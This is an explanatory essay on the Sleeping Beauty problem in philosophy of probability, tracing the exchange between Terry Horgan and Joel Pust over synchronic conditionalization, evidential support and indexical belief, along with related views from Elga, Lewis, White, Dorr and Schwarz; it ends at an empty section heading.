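# Joel Pust and Terry Horgan on updating in the Sleeping Beauty problem

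## The problem and Horgan's argument for one third (2000 to 2007)

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters tell a woman, Beauty, that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They will wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking before the second. The problem asks how confident she should be, when they wake her, that the coin landed heads. Most published answers are one third, as Ackermans (2026) notes in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, and the main rival is one half. Terry Horgan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends one third by having Beauty set aside her knowledge that the experimenters have woken her, assign probabilities without it, and then take it into account again. Joel Pust, who defends one half, objects that Beauty cannot set that knowledge aside in the way the argument needs. They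 also disagree about the underlying question of whether a probability can measure how strongly a body of information supports a claim when nobody could have exactly that information.

### The experiment and some terms

Elga (2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. He found it among the examples in a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on decisions with imperfect memory. Robert Stalnaker, who had seen cases of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave the puzzle its name.

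In Horgan's (2007) version in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, Beauty learns the whole procedure on Sunday and goes to sleep. The experimenters wake her briefly on Monday. If the coin lands heads, she then sleeps until Wednesday and wakes naturally. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of the Monday waking and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She can't observe any difference between a Monday waking and a Tuesday one. Most writers think it makes no difference whether the toss comes before or after the Monday waking. Horgan also specifies that the sleep is dreamless, which nobody else does as far as Ackermans knows.

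A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Thirders say that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3, and halfers say it should be 1/2.

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. When one learns E, one's new probability for a hypothesis should be one's old probability for it given E. That conditional probability is the old probability of the hypothesis and E together, divided by the old probability of E. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and reports that the number is even. The probability of a six was 1/6 and the probability of an even number was 1/2, so the new probability of a six is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. One eliminates the possibilities that E excludes and scales up the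 probabilities of the others proportionally until they sum to 1.

Beauty's case is awkward for this rule because some of what she knows on waking is indexical. An indexical statement, such as "I am awake now", is one whose content depends on who makes it or when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's best-known example, in which he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Beauty lacks a similar belief about time, because she can know every detail of the procedure and still not know whether today is Monday.

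Combining the coin with the day gives four possibilities:

- H1: heads, and today is Monday.
- H2: heads, and today is Tuesday.
- T1: tails, and today is Monday.
- T2: tails, and today is Tuesday.

Once awake, Beauty can rule out H2, the possibility that the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday, because after heads the experimenters let her sleep through Tuesday. Horgan and Pust disagree mainly about what kind of exclusion this is.

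### The answers of Elga and Lewis

Elga reaches 1/3 by comparing the remaining possibilities in pairs. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would be in T1 or T2, and she should give these equal credence because they are exactly alike from the inside. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she would be in H1 or T1. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, so her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which is 1/2. H1 and T1 therefore get equal credence too, and all three get 1/3. Elga insists that no new information causes this drop from Sunday's 1/2, since Beauty was already certain that the experimenters would wake her on Monday. On his account, her credence changes because she now treats the day as relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that today is Monday and 0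 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is.

In his 2001 reply, David Lewis agreed that Beauty learns nothing relevant but drew the opposite conclusion. His governing principle, as Ackermans reconstructs it, is that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, so it should still be 1/2 when she wakes, with the other half split evenly between T1 and T2. When the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Some halfers, including Pust, avoid it by holding that her credence stays at 1/2 even after she learns the day.

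### Horgan's argument

In *Sleeping Beauty Awakened* (2004), Horgan argues, against both Elga and Lewis, that Beauty learns something relevant on waking and that ordinary conditionalization on it yields 1/3. Weintraub's *Sleeping Beauty* (2004), in the same journal issue, also defends 1/3 by arguing that Beauty receives new information. Among other thirders, according to Winkler's survey *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, Christopher Hitchcock and Bradley Monton side with Elga, while Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, like Horgan, count the waking itself as information.

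Horgan restates the full argument in his 2007 paper, which this account follows. Let A be the statement "I am awakened today by the experimenters". Beauty first brackets A, meaning that she sets it aside to ask what the rest of her information supports. Horgan adds in a note that she must also bracket her knowledge that she is awake now, since that too would rule out H2. She keeps her knowledge of the procedure and the coin, and her knowledge that today is either Monday or Tuesday.

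She gives each of the four possibilities a preliminary probability of 1/4 relative to her remaining information. She then conditionalizes on A. A is false in H2 and true in the other three possibilities, so its preliminary probability is 3/4, and the probability of each of those three rises from 1/4 to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Pust objects that her probability for H2 must be zero, and Horgan addresses this objection in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

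| Possibility | Preliminary probability, with A bracketed | Probability after conditionalizing on A |
|---|---|---|
| H1 (heads, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| H2 (heads, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 0 |
| T1 (tails, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T2 (tails, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Heads is now true only in H1, so its probability is 1/3.

A can count as new even though Beauty knew on Sunday that the experimenters would wake her at least once, because that leaves open whether they wake her on whichever day is today. H2 is a possibility about today that fits everything she knew on Sunday but not what she knows after waking. Horgan grants that if H2 were actual, she would be asleep and unable to think about the problem, but he does not regard this as a reason to leave H2 off the list.

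Horgan's disagreement with Elga is partly about the meaning of "new information". Elga stipulates that a person receives new information only when her evidence rules out a possible world, meaning a complete way things might have gone. A rules out no such world, because Beauty still wakes on Monday if the coin lands heads. A excludes only the Tuesday position within that world. So Elga could accept that A excludes H2 and still deny that Beauty gains information in his sense. Their remaining disagreement is about method. Elga concludes that the case raises a new question about how rational people should update their beliefs over time, whereas Horgan thinks the old rule works once Beauty applies it to the right starting probabilities.

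Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, shows why A might bear on the coin by imagining a bystander who stays awake beside Beauty on both days, knows the procedure, and has also lost track of the day. When he sees Beauty wake, he gains evidence against heads, because she could have slept through the day only if the coin had landed heads. Beauty has access to the same fact when she wakes. Russell acknowledges that the bystander could instead have seen her sleep through the day and become certain of heads, whereas Beauty could never have discovered that she was sleeping through it. He argues that this difference does not cancel the evidence she does get. A halfer can still answer that the bystander was unsure, a moment earlier, whether Beauty would wake, and that Beauty never was.

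Horgan calls this updating synchronic because Beauty works out the quarters at the same time as she updates on A. In the familiar, diachronic kind of updating, a person starts from probabilities she held earlier. Beauty did not hold these quarters on Sunday, when she knew what day it was, and she does not hold them on waking, since she knows A as soon as she can think at all. Horgan regards this as a mild extension of normal practice. Even someone who updates on a report about a die, he would say, relies on probabilities relative to only part of what she now knows, namely everything except the report. That part happens to be all the pertinent information she had a minute before. In Beauty's case, that part was never all she had, but Horgan thinks the difference does not matter. He calls the position Bayesian thirdism, but disowns the subjectivist views about the nature of probability that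 often go with the label "Bayesian".

### What supports the equal quarters

The 2007 paper assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four possibilities without deriving these values. They follow from three assumptions about Beauty's information with A set aside: heads has probability 1/2, Monday has probability 1/2, and the coin and the day are independent. Ackermans, who needs the same numbers for a variant in which Beauty dreams, defends the second assumption by the symmetry between the days and the third on the grounds that the day is normally irrelevant to a coin toss. Beauty knows that the waking schedule links the coin and the day, but it specifies only the days on which she will wake. While she ignores whether she has woken, it gives her no information about how the coin's outcome and today's date are related.

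Elga's own principle of indifference would not be enough to justify the quarters. It covers positions that seem the same to the person in them, such as T1 and T2, and being awake on Monday is not at all like being in dreamless sleep on Tuesday. Russell thinks that no such principle is required, because the quarters come from the conventions by which people read puzzles. If a story puts a goat behind one of three doors, readers take the doors to be equally likely. This is a reasonable defence of the numbers, but it presupposes that H2 is among the cases to which one should assign them.

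Wolfgang Schwarz makes a more searching criticism in the blog post *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty*, written after a workshop at which Horgan defended one third and Schwarz one half. Schwarz complains that Horgan leaves out Beauty's memory of what she believed on Sunday. He argues that a rational person should trust her earlier self if she has learned nothing relevant since. On Sunday Beauty was certain that what she learned next would include having just been woken, so taking that for granted did not change her credence in heads, which was 1/2. She should therefore stay at 1/2 when she wakes. This reasoning requires both her Monday state and her Tuesday state to count as direct successors of her Sunday state, which Schwarz thinks is natural given the drug. He also objects that Horgan makes Beauty start from the probabilities of someone who has forgotten everything she ever learned, when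 she could have kept her Sunday beliefs and revised them.

Neither complaint shows that the quarters are wrong as a measure of what Beauty's remaining information supports. The quarters already give heads 1/2, as on Sunday, and A then changes that figure. Schwarz comes close to conceding this when, following a suggestion by David Chalmers, he separates two questions. The first is how Beauty should revise her earlier beliefs, and he answers 1/2. The second is what probability an ideal thinker would give heads on Beauty's Monday evidence alone, and the answer to that might be 1/3.

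### White's waking device

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, set thirders a different kind of test. He replaced the reliable wake-up with a device that has a chance c of waking Beauty each time the experimenters switch it on. They switch it on once after heads, on Monday, and twice after tails, on Monday and Tuesday. With c = 1 this is the original problem. If c is less than 1, Beauty may sleep through the entire experiment, so even a halfer must agree that waking gives her new evidence for tails, because the device has two chances to wake her after tails and only one after heads.

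White has the halfer conditionalize on the statement "I am awakened at least once". After heads its probability is c. After tails it is 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², since it fails only if the device fails on both days. The coin is fair, so the halves cancel and the new probability of heads is

c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1/(3 − c).

At c = 1 this is 1/2, the halfer's answer to the original problem. At c = 1/2 it is 0.4, and as c shrinks towards zero it approaches 1/3. White considers this a good result for halfers. The thirders' arguments give 1/3 whatever the value of c, which he thinks cannot be right. He argues that Beauty's credence in heads should vary with c, because the smaller c is, the more a second try improves her chances of waking at all, relative to a single try. In a footnote he makes the same objection to Horgan's argument.

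White also offers a more dramatic case, in which c is 0.1 and, after tails, the experimenters switch on the device every day for twenty-five days. Beauty's chance of waking at least once is now 0.1 after heads and about 0.93 after tails, and White finds it incredible that the thirder's answer should still be the same as at c = 1. If the thirder spreads her preliminary probabilities evenly over the twenty-five days and two outcomes, and then conditionalizes on A, her credence in heads is 1/26, or about 0.04, for every value of c. Conditionalizing on "at least once" instead gives about 0.10 when c is 0.1. The thirder is therefore already more confident of tails than White's own calculation would make her, so his complaint must be that her credence doesn't change with c.

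Horgan accepts the constancy and defends it. In the two-day case the quarters are the same as before. The preliminary probability of H1 together with A is now c/4, and so is that of T1 with A and of T2 with A, while H2 with A has probability 0. A as a whole has probability 3c/4, and the probability of heads given A is

(c/4) / (3c/4) = 1/3,

whatever c may be. White's mistake, according to Horgan, is to conditionalize on too little. "I am awakened at least once" follows from "I am awakened today", given the set-up, but not the other way round, and a person should conditionalize on the strongest relevant information she has. Horgan agrees with White about how the chance of at least one waking depends on c. He denies only that Beauty's credence must therefore depend on it too.

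The likelihoods show why c drops out. With the day unknown, the probability of A is c/2 after heads and c after tails, because after heads there is an even chance that today is the day on which the device stays off. The ratio is therefore 1 to 2 however reliable the device is. For "at least once" the ratio is 1 to 2 − c, which depends on c. After tails, a more reliable device is more likely to have woken Beauty on its first try, and a second waking does not affect whether she wakes at least once.

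Another thirder, Dorr, uses White's reasoning against halfers in *A challenge for halfers*. His variant replaces White's device with a skylight, through which Beauty sees the weather as soon as she wakes. Each day's weather is independently one of n equally likely kinds. If she sees drizzle, she learns that she wakes at least once in drizzle. This is more likely with two wakings than with one, and conditionalizing on it gives heads a credence of n/(3n − 1), which is White's formula with 1/n in place of c. The result is 1/2 if there is one kind of weather, 0.4 if there are two, and close to 1/3 if there are many. Any real waking comes with shadows on the ceiling, traffic noise and some degree of hunger, so a halfer who reasons like White ends up near 1/3 in every realistic version of the experiment. Dorr also considers a case in which Beauty wakes with her eyes shut, knowing that whatever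 weather she sees on opening them will lower her credence in heads. He says it would be absurd for her to keep her credence at 1/2 until she looks.

According to Dorr, neither the weather nor c should matter because evidence is partly about one's own position in the world, and this part can weaken as the rest grows stronger. Horgan argues that White's case is a serious problem for thirders like Elga, who deny that Beauty gains new information, and that it therefore favours his own version of the one-third view. This seems too strong, because Elga denies only that Beauty gains information that rules out possible worlds, and he could still adopt Dorr's explanation.

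The answer would also be independent of c without Horgan's preliminary probabilities of 1/4 each. Suppose that Beauty instead gave H1 a preliminary probability of 1/2, H2 zero, and T1 and T2 1/4 each. Conditionalizing on A would again make c cancel, but the probability of heads would be 1/2 for every value of c, even the smallest, where White's halfer and the thirder both give an answer close to 1/3. Horgan's answer is independent of c because he uses "today" instead of "at least once", and it is 1/3 because Beauty gives H2 a preliminary probability of 1/4.

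## Pust's objection and Horgan's reply in Synthese (2008)

Pust's objection and Horgan's reply appeared in successive issues of *Synthese* in 2008, but both papers existed about a year earlier. In his January 2007 article on White's waking device, Horgan lists the reply as in press and thanks Pust for comments, so he presumably had the objection in mind when he explained there what Beauty must bracket.

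In *Horgan on sleeping beauty* (2008), Pust credits Horgan with the clearest account of why Beauty has evidence against heads when she wakes. He argues that the account fails because it ignores some important facts about epistemic probability, which depends on what a thinker knows. The steps below reconstruct his argument and are modelled on a numbered argument in his earlier paper *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* (2007).

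1. An epistemic probability is a degree of belief that would be rational in some possible epistemic situation, meaning a total state of knowledge and evidence that the thinker could be in.
2. In every epistemic situation that Beauty could be in, she is certain that she is awake now.
3. So "I am awake now" always has an epistemic probability of 1 for her.
4. Given the procedure, H2 (heads, and today is Tuesday) is incompatible with her being awake now.
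5. So H2 has probability 0 and A, the statement "I am awakened today by the experimenters", has probability 1. Conditionalizing on a statement that already has probability 1 changes nothing.

Horgan accepts that Beauty would be asleep if H2 were actual, so he and Pust agree about the fourth step. The second step is compatible with Beauty spending most of the experiment asleep, because in dreamless sleep she has no beliefs and weighs no evidence, and so is not in an epistemic situation. Whenever she is in one, she is awake and can tell that she is.

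This depends on the sleep being dreamless, as Horgan stipulates. A thinker cannot doubt that she is conscious, but she could be conscious in a dream without being awake. Ackermans uses this possibility by giving Beauty a lucid dream, in which she knows that she is asleep and cannot yet rule out H2. Horgan's stipulation excludes this possibility from his version of the experiment, which helps Pust.

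Pust does not object to bracketing in general. Someone who updates on a report about a die can set the report aside because she might not have heard it. But Pust argues that Beauty cannot similarly set aside the fact that she is awake.

In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan and Mahtani (2013) say that Pust's paper contains two objections to arguments for one third. Horgan's reply centres on one of them, the claim that H2 has a preliminary probability of zero.

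### How much depends on H2

The following numbers are an illustration and come from neither paper. They compare Horgan's starting point with two that give H2 no probability.

| | All four equal | H2 at zero, heads kept at 1/2 | H2 at zero, the other three equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (heads, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| H2 (heads, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 (tails, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
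| T2 (tails, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads before conditionalizing on A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads after conditionalizing on A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If H2 starts at zero and heads keeps the 1/2 that a fair coin suggests, A makes no difference and the halfer is right. A thirder could instead start the other three possibilities at 1/3 each, but then she has assumed her answer rather than derived it by conditionalization. She would need another reason for the thirds, such as Elga's comparison of the possibilities in pairs, which Pust's objection does not affect. So even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that Horgan's derivation fails, and one third could still be the right answer.

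The exact figure for H2 matters less than whether it is zero. Let x be the preliminary probability of H2, and keep heads at 1/2. H1 then has probability 1/2 − x, A has probability 1 − x, and the probability of heads given A is

(1/2 − x) / (1 − x).

This is 1/2 when x is 0, about 0.44 when x is 0.1, and 1/3 when x is 1/4. Any positive x puts heads below 1/2. A halfer who gives H2 some probability and wants to conditionalize on A must therefore start with heads above 1/2 to end up at 1/2. If H2 gets 1/4, for example, she needs 3/8 for H1 and 3/8 for tails, so her prior for heads is 5/8. That is hard to defend for a fair coin, so a halfer has good reason to deny from the start that H2 has any probability.

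### The argument about one's own existence

*Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* is about whether a person can treat her own existence as evidence for anything. Pust starts from a common definition. E is evidence for H, relative to background knowledge K, if and only if

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K).

If K already includes E, the two sides are equal, and E cannot count as evidence. Most known facts can be taken out of K by considering a situation in which one did not yet know them, or might not have known them. Pust argues that this cannot be done with "I exist" or "I am conscious", because nobody could ever rationally doubt either. He extends this to whatever follows from one's existence together with the rest of one's background knowledge. This covers A, because Beauty knows the procedure and knows that today is Monday or Tuesday, and on those days she is awake only if the experimenters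 have woken her. Given that knowledge, A follows from her being awake.

Pust defends the claim that one's own existence must have probability 1 by adapting a standard argument about betting. Philosophers often argue that a person's degrees of belief are defective if they would lead her to accept bets she is sure to lose, and if someone could work this out without special knowledge of the world. A person who bets against her own existence is in that position. Suppose Beauty's credence in being awake now were 3/4. She would then consider 25 pence a fair price for a bet paying £1 if she is not awake now. She can only make the bet while awake, so she would lose her 25 pence every time. This is a good argument against holding such a credence, but Horgan never recommends that credence, since he has Beauty work out the probabilities of 1/4 while fully aware that she is awake.

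The closest parallel to Horgan's reasoning in the paper concerns the Doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many people there will ever be. In a toy version, the total is one, two or three, and each is equally likely. A person learns that she is the second to exist. This rules out a total of one and favours two over three, because her chance of being second is one in two if there are two people and one in three if there are three. Some critics reply that she should first have counted her existence as evidence for a larger total. If she weights the totals one, two and three in the ratio 1:2:3 before considering her birth rank, the two effects cancel, and totals of two and three are equally likely again.

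Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who defend this reply, admit that its starting probabilities are "ones we literally could never have had". They regard this as an ordinary difficulty about evidence one already has, and suggest using hypothetical probabilities to avoid it. Pust is sympathetic to hypothetical probabilities in most cases, but objects that no rational thinker could have them here, because she would have to be uncertain whether she exists. In a note to this passage, he says that some of the same ideas create difficulties for a recent solution to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and cites his paper on Horgan.

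Beauty's certainty differs from this in that it concerns the present moment. Pust discusses "I exist now" using a well-known example in which twelve marksmen each fire twelve rounds at a prisoner and all miss. Pust agrees that the prisoner has evidence that they meant to miss, but thinks this evidence is something like "No bullet hit me" or "I exist after the firing squad fires", which the prisoner could have failed to know. "I exist now" is harder to classify. If it expresses the same thing at every moment, the prisoner has always been certain of it. If it expresses something different at each moment, he might earlier have been unsure of what it now expresses, but even then he was certain that he existed at that time. So at most, his *continued* existence is evidence.

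Statements that avoid the word "now" help Beauty less than they help the prisoner. On Sunday she was certain that she would be awake on Monday, and therefore at least once. "I am awake on Tuesday" would establish that the coin landed tails, but she does not learn it, because she does not know what day it is. If her waking is evidence about the coin, that evidence must be essentially indexical, as Horgan says it is. Pust's earlier paper leaves open whether anything essentially indexical could be evidence about the coin.

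### Horgan's reply

Horgan grants that Beauty could not be in an epistemic situation in which H2 is true, but replies that this is irrelevant. H2 has evidential support of degree 1/4 relative to the information that remains after bracketing, whether or not anyone could have exactly that information.

Horgan rejects the first step of the argument, which identifies epistemic probabilities with rational degrees of belief in possible situations. He can accept the second step, that Beauty is always certain of being awake, because on his view her certainty does not limit what a smaller body of information supports.

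The idea that support does not require a possible believer has some appeal. Facts about the early universe, for example, might make it very unlikely that any conscious creature would ever exist, although nobody could know those facts without also knowing that at least one did. It seems odd to conclude that those facts support only the existence of conscious creatures. Pust could answer that the low probability is a physical chance, which does not depend on anyone's knowledge. Physical chance would give Horgan a probability of 1/2 for heads, but it would not give him a probability for the day, because no chance process decides whether today is Monday or Tuesday. To get 1/4 for H2, he needs a relation of support that applies to the day as well as to the coin.

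### From support to belief

Pust had already argued against this kind of reply in his 2007 paper, where he addressed philosophers who distinguish two sorts of probability. One of them, James Hawthorne, holds that a rational person has degrees of belief, which change as she learns, and a separate measure of how strongly statements support one another. On his view, her degree of belief in a hypothesis at any time should equal the support that her total evidence gives it. Pust finds this approach extremely plausible for ordinary evidence, but thinks it leads to a dilemma when the evidence is one's own existence.

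For Beauty, the dilemma would be that the degrees of support either are or are not degrees of belief that somebody could rationally have. If they are, "I am awake now" has a value of 1, H2 has a value of 0, and Horgan's calculation cannot begin. If they are not, A may increase the support for tails from 1/2 to 2/3, but there is no possible situation in which Beauty lacks A and has the lower degree of belief. Pust thinks that this second option loses the ordinary idea of evidence, which is that evidence for a hypothesis makes it rational to be more confident in a situation where one knows the evidence than in one where one does not.

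Horgan clearly takes the second option. This creates a difficulty for him, because he says that Beauty gains new information and updates on it, but on this option her beliefs never move from the quarters to the thirds. Still, his answer to the puzzle does not require them to. Under Hawthorne's rule, Beauty should match her beliefs to the support given by her *total* evidence, which includes A and which she actually has. She never has to match them to the support given by the smaller body of information. The quarters would then be a step in working out what her total evidence supports, and the result would be 1/3 for heads even if A did not count as "evidence" in Pust's sense.

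Pust allows for something similar in a note at the end of the 2007 paper. His argument leaves open whether one's existence is evidence in an "absolute" sense, in which E is evidence for H when the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed figure above one half. This sense involves no clear comparison with a situation where one does not know E. He considers it less interesting, partly because it allows a tautology to confirm an empirical hypothesis. But Beauty's question is also about an absolute figure, namely how confident she should be of heads now. She could answer it without knowing whether waking made her more or less confident than she would otherwise have been.

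Horgan still has to show that the degrees of support have the values he gives them and that Beauty's beliefs should follow them. He can't establish the values by considering what a rational person would believe given only the smaller body of information, since no such person could exist. Betting arguments don't help either. Rudolf Carnap and others used them to justify their measures of support, but Pust points out that, if his own betting argument is sound, such arguments would also require a measure of support to give one's existence a value of 1. That leaves the symmetry between the two days, the fairness of the coin, and the lack of any connection between the coin and the days. These seem enough to justify the value of 1/4, provided that the smaller body of information supports anything to a definite degree. Pust's objection is strongest against that assumption, because a support relation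 that never guides anyone's beliefs on the smaller body of information may not have definite values there.

### Schwarz and the two questions

In 2008, Schwarz criticized the other claim Horgan has to establish, that Beauty's beliefs should follow what her present evidence supports. His main objection is that Horgan leaves out her memory of what she believed on Sunday. It relies on a general principle about trusting one's earlier self. Suppose that yesterday a person had a certain credence in a claim, on the assumption that the next thing she learned would be E. If she has now learned E and nothing in between, and remembers that credence, Schwarz thinks she should adopt it. In Beauty's case, that credence in heads is 1/2.

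Schwarz's second objection uses a stronger principle, which requires Beauty to keep her Sunday credences, revised for new evidence, even if she has no direct evidence of what they were. He acknowledges the drawback that a person could then break a rule of rationality without being able to tell. He also notes that in discussion Horgan seemed to favour letting Beauty carry over her knowledge of the procedure from Sunday. Schwarz thinks this brings Horgan closer to his own position, and that a halfer can fairly ask why Beauty should not carry over her credence in heads too.

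A thirder can answer that the first principle works best when a person has a single next moment of learning. Beauty has only one moment that looks to her like the next one after Sunday if the coin lands heads, but two if it lands tails. Her Sunday credence did not account for which of these moments she would be in, because on Sunday she was in none of them. Schwarz's view that both wakings directly succeed her Sunday state would let the principle apply anyway. But without further argument, that view comes close to assuming that her position in the experiment has no bearing on the coin, which Horgan denies.

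At Chalmers's suggestion, Schwarz separates the question of how Beauty should revise her earlier beliefs from the question of what her present evidence supports. Horgan's reply to Pust, which appeals to degrees of support, concerns the second question. Schwarz concedes that the answer to it may be 1/3, but only in versions of the story where the principle about trusting one's earlier self does not apply. He thinks it does apply in the original version, where Beauty's memory of her Sunday credence is part of her present evidence. By his count, Horgan is right about one of the four combinations of question and version.

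If the task is to revise beliefs that Beauty already has, Pust's objection rules out the probabilities of 1/4 as a starting point, because she never held them and in Horgan's version never could have. A thirder would then need another explanation of how she gets from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3. If the task is to say what her present evidence supports, it does not matter that she never held those probabilities. The dispute is then about whether H2 can have a degree of support that nobody could ever have used as a degree of belief.

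## Evidential support, indexical knowledge and old evidence (2011 to 2020)

Pust's second reply to Horgan appeared online in 2011 and in print in *Synthese* in 2013. This time he lets Horgan treat the probabilities as degrees of evidential support, but asks what Beauty's information supports. "Today is Tuesday" does not express the same thing every day, so Horgan must explain what Beauty would be thinking if she thought it. Pust argues that if evidential support is to constrain rational belief, the most plausible account of it contradicts essential elements of Horgan's argument when combined with any of the three main accounts of indexical thought.

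On the best-known account, evidential support is a relation between propositions, the things people believe or doubt. In *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency and Relevance Confirmation* (2020), Pust finds versions of this account in Carnap, Brian Skyrms and Hawthorne. All three hold that a person's credences should match the support her total evidence gives.

### Three accounts of indexical thought

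The three accounts differ over what Beauty would believe in thinking "Today is Tuesday". The difficulties described here are a reconstruction.

On the direct reference account, associated with David Kaplan and John Perry, the word "today" contributes only the day itself to the proposition expressed. On Monday, "Today is Tuesday" therefore expresses the proposition that Monday is Tuesday, which could not be true. Horgan's calculation fails on this account because H2 does not have probability 1/4 on either day. If it is Monday, Beauty's remaining information gives H2 no support and A full support, since she knows that the experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands. Conditionalizing on A then leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. If it is Tuesday, H2 is equivalent to heads and has probability 1/2, but A is true only if the coin landed tails, so conditionalizing on A lowers the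 probability of heads to 0. Beauty also could not use these figures without knowing what day it is.

Defenders of direct reference usually add that people grasp propositions under "guises", and that rational belief depends on the guise as well as the proposition. Horgan would then have to assign degrees of support to propositions under guises. Pust could object that Beauty can think of a moment under the guise "now" only if she is conscious at that moment.

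Followers of Gottlob Frege hold instead that "now" expresses a way of thinking about a time that is available only at that time. So when Beauty thinks "I am awake now", she has a thought she could not have had on Sunday. The thought is contingent, since she might have been asleep then, so logic alone does not require it to have probability 1. But anyone who can have this thought is awake and certain that it is true, so a degree of support below 1 could never match the credence of someone able to consider it.

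On Lewis's account, the objects of belief are properties rather than propositions. To believe that it is Tuesday is to ascribe to oneself the property of being located on Tuesday. This account suits Horgan best, because the four possibilities become four positions that Beauty might occupy, and he can ask how strongly her information supports her being in each. In H2, however, she is in dreamless sleep and ascribes nothing to herself. If degrees of support are meant to guide how a thinker divides her confidence among the positions she might occupy, it is hard to see why any confidence should go to a position in which she is not thinking.

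Direct reference causes the same trouble for a halfer who gives T1 and T2 a credence of 1/4 each as it does for Horgan, since on any given day one of the two would express an impossibility. The other difficulties depend on the requirement that support constrain belief, which Horgan needs to accept only for Beauty's total evidence.

In a related argument in *Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2012), Pust claims that, on all three accounts, a thinker cannot grasp at one time what a statement containing "now" expresses at another. His later paper illustrates the problem with a woman watching an accurate clock. At 09:00 she is certain that it is 09:00, and a minute later she learns "It is now 09:01". If her earlier credence in that was zero, conditionalization requires her to divide by zero, which leaves all her credences undefined. If she had no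 credence in it, the rule does not apply to what she learns. By the same reasoning, Beauty on Sunday had no credence in what "Today is Monday" expresses after she wakes. This rules out any diachronic argument for 1/3 that starts from such Sunday credences, and it fits Pust's view that learning the day should leave her credence in heads at 1/2. Horgan's updating is synchronic, so it does not need those credences.

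### Horgan's response

Horgan answered Pust's second reply in "The Exchange Continued", an essay in his collection *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017). The collection also includes "Epistemic Probability", in which he sets out the general view of probability he reached by working on paradoxes.

In *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan makes a claim that bears on direct reference. He holds that epistemic probability is "weakly hyper-intensional", which means roughly that it can depend on how one describes a possibility, even when the descriptions could not differ in truth. A claim can therefore have a positive epistemic probability even if it is metaphysically impossible, that is, even if it could not have been true in any circumstances. He draws this lesson from the two-envelope paradox, in which a person chooses between two sealed envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other.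 Suppose that hers contains £10. It is then metaphysically impossible that the number of pounds actually in her envelope is twenty, because that number is ten, and ten could not have been twenty. But for all she knows the number is twenty, and it would be absurd to require her to give this a probability of zero.

"Today is Tuesday", thought on a Monday, is similar. If epistemic probability works as Horgan believes, H2 can have probability 1/4 even though Monday cannot be Tuesday. This is a good answer to the difficulty about direct reference, and halfers who give probabilities to days need something like it too.

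The envelope example is less effective against the other two difficulties. Beauty cannot seriously wonder whether she is asleep, in the way that the person with the envelope can wonder whether it contains £20. Horgan therefore also needs his claim that preliminary probabilities need not be ones that anyone held earlier. He makes this claim about Sleeping Beauty itself, so to persuade Pust he needs support from elsewhere, and the problem of old evidence provides some.

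### Old evidence

In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explains a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years, yet physicists regard it as strong evidence for the theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians have trouble agreeing with them. If E is already known, its probability is 1, and so

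P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Evidence that is already known therefore cannot raise the probability of anything.

Pust notes that many Bayesians respond to the problem of old evidence by using the credences that a person had before she knew the evidence, or would have if she did not know it. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo recalls in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) that Howson tried to subtract the data from what is known. Neither method works for Beauty, because she never has credences about today without knowing that she is awake.

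A more objective response is that the drift supports the theory to some degree whatever anyone knows. Nevin Climenhaga, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, defends a general version of this view, on which epistemic probabilities are mind-independent relations between propositions and determine which degrees of belief are rational. He also argues that interpreting them as degrees of belief gives wrong answers about old evidence, including wrong values for the probabilities in Bayes' theorem. If he is right, anyone who reasons about familiar data needs degrees of support, so Horgan did not invent them to rescue his answer to one puzzle. Plenty of people have been ignorant of the drift, however, and this difference from Beauty's case matters to Pust.

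### Generalized conditionalization

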